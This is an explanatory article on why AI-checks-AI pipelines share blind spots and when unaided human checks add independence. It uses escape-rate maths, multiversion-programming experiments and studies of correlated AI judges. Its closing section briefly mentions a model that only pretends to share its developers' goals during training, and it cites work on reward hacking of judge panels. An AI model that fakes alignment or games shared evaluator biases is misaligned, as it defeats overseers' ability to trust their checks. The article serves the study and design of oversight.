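# Human-only checks on AI: which tasks need unaided people, and how to verify that people did them

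## What a human-only check is

A human-only check is an evaluation, attack or judgment that people carry out without AI. Organisations keep such checks to catch what their AI checks miss. AI systems now write, review and attack software and grade one another's answers, and systems trained on much the same data tend to go wrong on the same cases. People working without AI may go wrong on different cases, but they are slower and more expensive than a model, and an outsider who relies on their work usually cannot tell whether they used AI.

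Suppose an online store uses a language model to write its refund code. The code checks each refund against the price of the order but never adds up earlier refunds, so a customer who paid $100 can collect $60 twice. A second model reviews the code and passes it because each refund stays within the price. A third model rates the review as thorough and writes a three-line summary. An engineer reads the summary and clicks "approve".

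No check here was independent of AI, although a person took part and the company's records will show a human approval. The engineer knew only what the grading model had written. If all three models miss bugs in running totals, the summary won't mention this one, and a more careful engineer reading the same three lines would also have approved.

The grading model in this story is an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. AI judges also score models' answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to measure what a model can do. To interpret a model's score, researchers compare it with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks. If some of those people asked a chatbot, the baseline partly measures the chatbot. Both people and models also do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find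 its failures before others do. People help to train models as well. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how OpenAI has people score its models' answers and uses the scores to improve them. An organisation could reserve any of these jobs for unaided people.

### Four properties

The word "human" covers four different claims about a check, and proof of one is not proof of the next.

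*Presence* means that a real person did the check. The engineer who clicked "approve" was present. A freelancer who casts five votes from five accounts on a rating website is also present, although the site counts five people instead of one.

*Uniqueness* means that each person counts once. The website could make its five raters prove that they are five different people, perhaps with personhood credentials, which are digital tokens that show the holder is a real person without revealing who. But all five could still paste the question into the same chatbot and submit its response, in which case the site would have, in effect, one chatbot's answer instead of five people's.

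*Unaided work* means that no AI contributed to the judgment. Five engineers who review the refund code on paper, in a room with no phones or computers, are present, are different people, and work unaided. They may still all miss the bug. If the written requirement reads "a refund may not exceed the price of the order", they could apply the limit to each refund separately, just as the models did.

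*Independence* means that the checkers' errors differ from the machine's, so the people tend to catch the cases the machine misses. A supervisor can see that work is unaided by watching one session, but independence shows only when someone compares what the people missed with what the AI missed over many cases. Independence is also always relative to another checker. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on what happens when one family of models writes, defends and attacks the same software, Ghanem (2026) points out that a reviewer may be independent of one builder and correlated with another.

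An independent check does not have to involve a person. Ghanem cites the memory sanitiser, a tool that monitors a running program and flags illegal uses of memory by fixed rules. It does not share a language model's tendencies, so it is an independent check for the faults it covers. Unaided people are therefore one possible source of independence among several, and whether they provide it is an empirical question.

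Few checks need all four properties. Uniqueness isn't an issue when one expert reads one piece of code, but a poll of a thousand raters is worthless unless each rater is a different person. A signature meant to make someone accountable for the outcome needs little more than presence. Problems arise when an organisation establishes only presence and its customers or regulators assume it has established independence.

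### Human-only and "human in the loop"

Companies often respond to worries about AI by promising a "human in the loop". Axios gives the phrase three possible meanings. AI may assist a person who gives the instructions. AI may do the work and hand control to a person at key moments, as OpenAI's web agent Operator did when a site asked for a password or payment details. Or a person may review the finished product. In all three arrangements, the person could end up only accepting or rejecting what an AI proposes.

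In a human-only check, people form their judgment from the material itself: the code, the exam question, the transcript of a conversation. AI may well have produced that material, but it must not help people judge it, and a ready-made verdict counts as help. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. The cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. If the engineer in the refund story had read the code before the summary, the company would have had a different and better check for about an hour's work.

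Ghanem also describes how people slide out of such arrangements. A person *in* the loop approves each action, a person *on* the loop watches actions as they happen, and a person *out* of the loop gets a summary afterward. People get moved out of the loop under two pressures. Overseers tend to stop looking when a system is usually right, and when a system works in seconds, human approval delays it so much that somebody will want to remove that step. The refund engineer has the authority of someone in the loop, since nothing ships without the engineer's click, but no more information than someone out of it.

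Vidmar (2026), in a newsletter on AI engineering, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission to act, and concludes that approval had become a reflex. That may be right, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless. A better test would be to slip in requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

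A person in the loop can still be useful. The engineer Addy Osmani argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that every change to a program needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that nobody has to read the code line by line, and other review methods sometimes work better. This role deliberately doesn't require unaided work. It gives the company someone who answers for the result, which is valuable, but not a second opinion from outside AI.

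### Separate checkers before AI

The idea that a safeguard should depend on more than one party is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it as a design principle for secure computers, called "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or people, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

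The same list contains a less famous principle, "least common mechanism", which is to minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on. The two principles should be applied together, because if both keyholders ask the same model whether to turn the key, deceiving that model once may be enough to open the lock.

Software engineers turned separation into a rule about organisations. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, maintains a standard numbered 1012 for verification and validation, the work of establishing that software meets its requirements and serves its purpose. In an annex to the standard's 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defines an independent check by three parameters:

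- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test and analysis tools.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation runs the check, chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence: the developers do not control the budget, so they cannot starve the check of money.

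For software whose failure could cost lives, regulations and standards generally demand all three. IEEE (2025) lists a newer edition, published in August 2025.

These criteria cover who does the checking, who directs it and who pays for it. They are a proxy for whether the checkers' mistakes differ from the developers', which an organisation chart cannot show directly. The proxy was reasonable for people, though never perfect. Ghanem argues that it fails when checkers and developers share a model. Two firms with separate staff, management and funding can meet the standard and still have the same blind spots if they license the same model.

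Under the 2004 annex, technical independence requires checkers who share a tool with the developers to test it for errors that could mask errors in the software. A strict reader could apply this rule to AI models, but IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use, and a firm could plausibly claim the exemption for a popular model. The rule was also meant for tools that are recognisably shared, such as compilers. Two AI products with different names may be built on the same base model or trained on largely overlapping data, and users could not tell from the labels. Ghanem notes that changing vendors removes only part of what two models have in common, because vendors train on much of the same public text and code.

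How much this matters in practice is still partly unknown. Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one family fail together across all three jobs of building, defending and attacking, but nobody has yet measured this directly. Measurements of pairs of AI-written programs and of models that judge other models point the same way.

### How far AI checks AI in late 2026

Anthropic's model Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team that makes Claude Code, according to Osmani (2026) in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, puts Claude's share of merged code across the company at about 80% and calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer", while human engineers direct the work and are responsible for final approval. An automated reviewer checks nearly every proposed change but cannot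 approve any of them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

Wang and two colleagues (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that once AI reviews were deep and covered most changes, the team began to look for the least human review time that does not raise reverts (changes the team has to undo) or incidents. The process works well by that measure. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that had to be undone fell by more than 40%. But reverts and incidents only count failures that somebody noticed, so a flaw that every reviewer misses adds to neither until it does visible harm.

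paddo's complaint is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own work, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is one developer's log, with no count of what a second pass by Claude would have turned up, so it cannot separate a shared blind spot from the ordinary benefit of looking twice. It does show how much a single clean review can leave behind.

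Other companies are moving the same way. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey. Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

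AI models also test other AI models. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's main broad test of how a new model behaves. People first write about 1,150 scenario descriptions. An investigator model then probes the new model in simulated situations, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. One audit takes 2,300 sessions. Anthropic gives the results weight. In its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, the summary of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) begins with this audit and then adds what monitoring of internal use had caught. Another Anthropic safety report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

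Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for other companies, recommends layers of AI review, with human review reserved for regulated and critical code. This is one answer to which checks people should keep, but it leaves open whether the human reviewers may use AI themselves. If they may not, it is also unclear how anyone who wasn't present could know that they didn't.

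## Why a second checker helps only if it fails on different cases

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks and an AI reviewer misses 20% of mistakes in general. If the reviewer catches this model's mistakes as often as it catches anyone else's, 2% of tasks will end with an uncaught mistake. But when the same tasks are hard for both, far more mistakes get through, and adding reviewers of the same kind helps little.

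### The escape rate

The escape rate is the share of cases in which the maker introduces a flaw and every check misses it. To work it out, let x stand for a single case, such as one refund rule that a model has to turn into code. Two probabilities vary from case to case:

- b(x) is the probability that the maker introduces a flaw in case x.
- t(x) is the probability that the checker misses a flaw in case x, if there is one.

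Assume that within any one case the checker's luck has nothing to do with the maker's. A flaw then escapes in case x with probability b(x)t(x), and the escape rate is the average of this product over all the cases that come up in practice. Writing E[ ] for such an average:

E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t)

E[b] is the maker's overall flaw rate and E[t] is the checker's overall miss rate, so E[b]E[t] is the simple multiplication from above. The covariance, Cov(b,t), measures whether b and t rise and fall together. It is positive if the checker tends to be more likely to miss flaws in the cases where the maker is more likely to make them, negative if it tends to be less likely to miss them there, and zero if there is neither tendency.

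Ghanem applies this formula to AI models that build and review software. The formula comes from a model that Eckhardt and Lee built for several programs doing the same job side by side, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Littlewood and Miller generalised that model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989).

Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard, perhaps because the right refund depends on earlier refunds. The maker errs in 60% of these cases, and the AI checker misses 90% of the flaws. In the other cases, the maker errs 4.4% of the time and the checker misses 12.2% of the flaws. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%, but a flaw escapes in 54% of the hard cases (0.6 × 0.9) and about 0.5% of the rest, which makes 5.9% of all cases. Covariance accounts for 3.9 of those 5.9 percentage points, and more than 90% of the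 escaped flaws are in the hard cases.

An organisation can't look up b(x) and t(x) for a real task, but it can estimate how much they overlap. Ghanem proposes the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the observed escape rate divided by the product of the maker's flaw rate and the checker's miss rate. The miss rate has to be measured on flaws planted without the maker's involvement. Here the ratio is 5.9% divided by 2%, or about 2.9. A ratio of 1 means the maker and checker fail independently, a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases, and a lower ratio means the checker is most reliable on the cases where the maker tends to fail.

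Dividing the checker's 59% miss rate on the maker's own flaws by its 20% miss rate on planted flaws gives the same number, about 2.9. A vendor who tested this checker only on planted flaws could truthfully advertise a 20% miss rate, while its customers would experience 59%. The planted flaws need to be spread over cases as they occur in practice. If testers plant only obvious flaws, the ratio will be high even for a checker that shares no blind spots with the maker.

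### Adding another checker

Suppose the company can afford one more check, and that a flaw escapes only if both checkers miss it. It could buy a second AI checker with the same profile as the first, or hire a person who works alone and misses 40% of flaws in both hard and easy cases. In a third scenario, the company hires this person, but they go along with the AI in the hard cases and so miss 90% of the flaws there.

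| Checks | Second checker's misses, hard tenth | Second checker's misses, other cases | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI checker | – | – | 5.9% |
| Two AI checkers | 90% | 12.2% | 4.9% |
| AI checker and a person working alone | 40% | 40% | 2.4% |
| AI checker and a person who follows it in hard cases | 90% | 40% | 5.1% |

The second AI misses 20% of planted flaws and the person misses 40%, but the person is a much better second checker. Nearly all the flaws that got past the first AI are in the hard tenth, where the second AI also misses 90%, so it removes only about a sixth of the remaining flaws. The person removes 60% of them. It would take nine such AI checkers in a row to match one AI and this person. Even with no AI checker, the person would let through 4%, which is less than the two AIs together would.

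These figures favor the second AI because they assume its misses within a case are independent of the first AI's. Two copies of one model would probably also share misses within a case, leaving the escape rate closer to 5.9%.

A weaker but different checker can therefore be more useful than a stronger similar one. But a person who misses 40% of flaws in ordinary cases does worse than the second AI once they miss more than about 87% in the hard ones. The company can then end up paying for a person who misses nearly everything the AI misses, either because the hard cases are hard for everybody or because the person read the AI's verdict first and accepted it.

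Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a second checker can fail on very different cases from the first and still be so unreliable that two checkers of the first kind would do better. In the example, two AIs do better than an AI and a person if the person misses more than about 84% of flaws everywhere. The threshold is that high only because the AI's blind spot is so large.

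The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A checker who rejected everything would reduce the escape rate to zero but be useless, so a comparison has to count good work rejected as well as bad work accepted.

### People fail together too

The example idealises the person as equally good at everything. Eckhardt and Lee were writing about human programmers, and their result implies that working separately is not enough to make people's failures independent.

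They imagined a large population of programmers who could each have written a given program. Let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Pick two programmers at random, and suppose they never communicate. The chance that both their programs fail on a randomly chosen input is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

This is the earlier formula with the same function in both places, which turns the covariance into a variance. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they share the same condition, even though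 neither coin affects the other.

The gap can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical but plausible-looking spread of difficulty across inputs, in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and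 compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs, and about half of all the faults involved more than one program.

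The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. They didn't blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already debugged it. The mistakes they describe are ordinary. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several.

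The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year, so the factor of ten is not a reliable estimate for other settings. But later experiments also found dependence, according to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports it again for programs written by AI agents.

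Extra people can still help. According to the same review, when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were worse than some single programs. But the experiment rules out calculating the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual ones. For human-only checks, this means that a second unaided person usually adds less than the first, and how much less has to be measured.

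### Making checkers differ on purpose

If people left to themselves make the same mistakes, one remedy is to require each team to use a different method. Littlewood and Miller studied this "forced diversity". Each method has its own pattern of hard cases, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be small or even negative. If it is negative, joint failures are in theory rarer than independence predicts.

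The 2001 review expresses doubt that anyone could justify counting on a negative covariance when building several versions of a program. Negative covariance looks more achievable in checking, because different methods are often good at finding different faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data on this from a laboratory experiment on railway signalling programs. Computer science students looked for eight faults planted in each of two programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. The analysis covers 27 readers and 36 testers.

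Some of the differences were striking. Only 15% of the readers missed one of the faults, while 94% of the testers did. With another fault it was 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. Overall the readers were slightly better, missing 43% of the faults to the testers' 48%. From these rates Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of students would miss:

- Two readers would miss 24.4% of the faults.
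- Two testers would miss 30.6%.
- One reader and one tester would miss 18.9%.

So a reader is better paired with a tester than with another reader, even though testers do worse on their own. The mixed pair does slightly better than the 20.6% expected if the two failed independently. That advantage comes entirely from one of the two programs. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two readers (19.9% against 23.5%). Sixteen faults is a small sample, and nobody actually worked in pairs, but this is a measured instance of the pattern in the worked example, with only human checkers.

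They also proved that if using one method twice works exactly as well as using the other twice, then using each once works better, provided the methods differ at all in which cases they tend to miss. When one method is clearly stronger, this rule no longer applies and the best combination has to be calculated. An organisation with two unaided reviewers could apply the rule by having one read the code and the other try to break the program.

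### Panels that vote

In the setups described so far, a single objection is enough to stop a flaw. Many AI evaluations instead use a panel of judges and go with the majority. The case for panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently, a larger panel is more accurate than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. With voters who are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

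The theorem depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent. Suppose the voters are still right 70% of the time overall, but they are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A large panel will get almost all of the first group right and almost all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy approaches 75% but never exceeds it, however many voters join. Eckhardt and Lee derived this kind of limit for programs that vote on an output. On any input where more than half the population of programs fails, adding two more programs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely.

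Making the voters more diverse is also less certain to help when two out of three have to agree than when one objection is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in the two-out-of-three case, and the 2001 review mentions constructed examples in which three versions built by a mix of methods do worse than three built by one method.

The *effective number of votes* expresses how much a panel loses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

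effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Averaging cancels random errors, but it cancels correlated errors less, so the panel is worth k votes if φ is 0 and a single vote if φ is 1.

As k grows, the result rises toward a limit of 1/φ, which is ten independent votes at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges on one test, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and puts the limit at about 2.6. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but Kohli got almost the same answer with a method that doesn't need this assumption.

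At that level of correlation, a tenth judge of the same kind would add 0.03 of a vote. A judge with a similar error rate but errors unrelated to those of the other nine would add about 0.4 of a vote if all ten counted equally, and a full vote if the panel gave it the right amount of extra weight.

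## How far AI systems make the same mistakes

On one test, Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Other researchers have measured how often models share mistakes on exam questions, programming tasks and forecasts, and nearly all find more overlap than chance would produce. How much more depends on what they count as the same mistake and how reliable the answer key is.

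### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The first dataset contained published answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. The average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second contained published answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. Pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

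This measure doesn't show whether the models tend to err on the same questions. A tempting wrong option would also attract people, so frequent matches don't prove that models are more alike than people are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two very good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is

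κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of four-option questions right agree on about 81% of them. If two real models of that accuracy agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

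Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their data, even after accounting for models that shared a company or architecture.

### Nine judges who err together

Kohli's main test has 1,000 items. Each pairs two sentences, and an AI judge decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each got between 28% and 36% of the items wrong.

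All nine AI judges were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. An organisation that asks people to check only the cases where its AI judges disagree would never see those unanimous errors.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. This table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulated panel whose judges err independently.

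| Task | Nine judges voting | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two hypotheses explains the events? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Better ways of combining the judges' votes helped little. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and using an algorithm that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Weighting the judges by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Prompting the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

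The same thing happens with larger panels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. Nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours people for two reasons. It draws ten of the hundred human labels separately for each item, instead of following the same individuals across items. It also scores those labels against the most common answer of the same hundred people, so an answer that most of them share can never count as wrong. If most of them fall for a trick question, their answer is treated as correct, and a model that gives the right answer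 is marked wrong.

### Newer judges and faulty answer keys

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer AI judges from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Ten small open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) were right only 63% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.2.

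Some of the overlap between the strong judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the answer key. Kohli avoided the dataset they judged, RewardBench 2, because models had helped produce its labels in several categories. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to fail together. If 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each misjudge 4% of the items, independently of each other, each judge looks 92% accurate against those labels. Their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46, even though their actual errors are independent.

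Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they ran this check on the ten weak judges, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels have little effect. Label errors could also have contributed to the rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found, since better models will more often agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

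Models also share errors on questions whose correct answers are hardly in doubt. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. One dataset contains simple statements, for example that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Even there, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.28.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models' internal activity provides a more independent check than their answers, since two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25). Across five datasets, two probes both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time,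 compared with 13.3% for two models answering directly, but only because the probes were more accurate.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the original 200-test screen on a million random inputs.

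Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, which is 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if programs failed independently. The students' ratio was higher, at about ten. This doesn't mean that agents are more independent than students, because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115. Among the Pascal programs, the ratio was 155.

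The 21 programs that failed on at least one input form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

Most of these failures come from one geometry problem, in which the program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification that would mislead any human or AI reader.

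### Judges that favour similar models

An AI judge can also be biased towards models like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This can happen when a judge shares a misconception with the model it is marking and so marks the error as correct.

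*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best on average, so a Qwen judge's preference for them would not by itself show favouritism. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from the other judges.

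Familiarity may explain part of this. On average, judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in answers from their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

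### Why models share mistakes

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is a shared origin. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, pairs of models from the same company matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could also spread mistakes between companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

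But ancestry is only part of the explanation. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family were barely more correlated than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Companies train on much of the same public text and use similar methods afterwards, and either could produce shared errors in models with no direct link. No one has cleanly separated these causes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training may contribute. When Hossain and colleagues tested this by training three small models on preferences, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used only about 200 training pairs, so the result is weak evidence about training at a large company.

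Models trained on the same text can also learn the same folk theory. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company's study of its own product, tested how well AI judges predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and measures which does better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with the real results at only about 0.2. Both were Gemini models, so their high agreement is unsurprising. But 15 human experts also agreed with one another (0.53), and they predicted the results no better than chance. Dooskin estimates that the 15 were equivalent to 1.8 independent experts.

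Finally, some cases are hard for everyone. This explanation matters most for human-only checks, because people would fail on those cases too. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the hundred human labellers disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A finer measure explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. So most of the overlap does not come from cases that divide people. It could still come from cases that are hard for models in particular, where an unaided person would help most.

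### What a mix of models recovers

Mixing models recovers some independence between their errors. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, even though the agents' programs failed together. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Excluding that program, single programs failed about 173 times on average. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

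Choosing a checker from another company adds only a little diversity. In the probe experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose slightly. That rate also depends on how often each model errs on its own. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is worth measuring a pair's rate before relying on it.

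Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The correlation is low partly because the models' error rates differ. If one judge errs on 8% of items and another on 34%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker judge repeats all of the stronger judge's errors. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench 2, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%.

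An organisation can't find its panel's shared errors by studying the panel's scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers were one point better and the judges didn't have that bias. Telling these situations apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a test with a known result or, possibly, the judgment of unaided people.

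Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, both have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. But the check misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

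Most of these measurements come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. Open-ended work allows many more wrong answers, so two models should give the same one less often, though two reviewers can still miss the same bug in differently worded reviews. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review or in judging long texts. The coding experiment is closer to such work, and its failures overlapped heavily, but it covers only one small specification.

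### Safety techniques that fail together

The same problem arises for the methods developers use to make models safe. Many developers rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far such safeguards would fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: rewarding a model for outputs that people prefer, doing the same with ratings from an AI, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that the last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, including a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Two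 less established techniques have more complementary weaknesses. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other reads and edits a model's internal representations.

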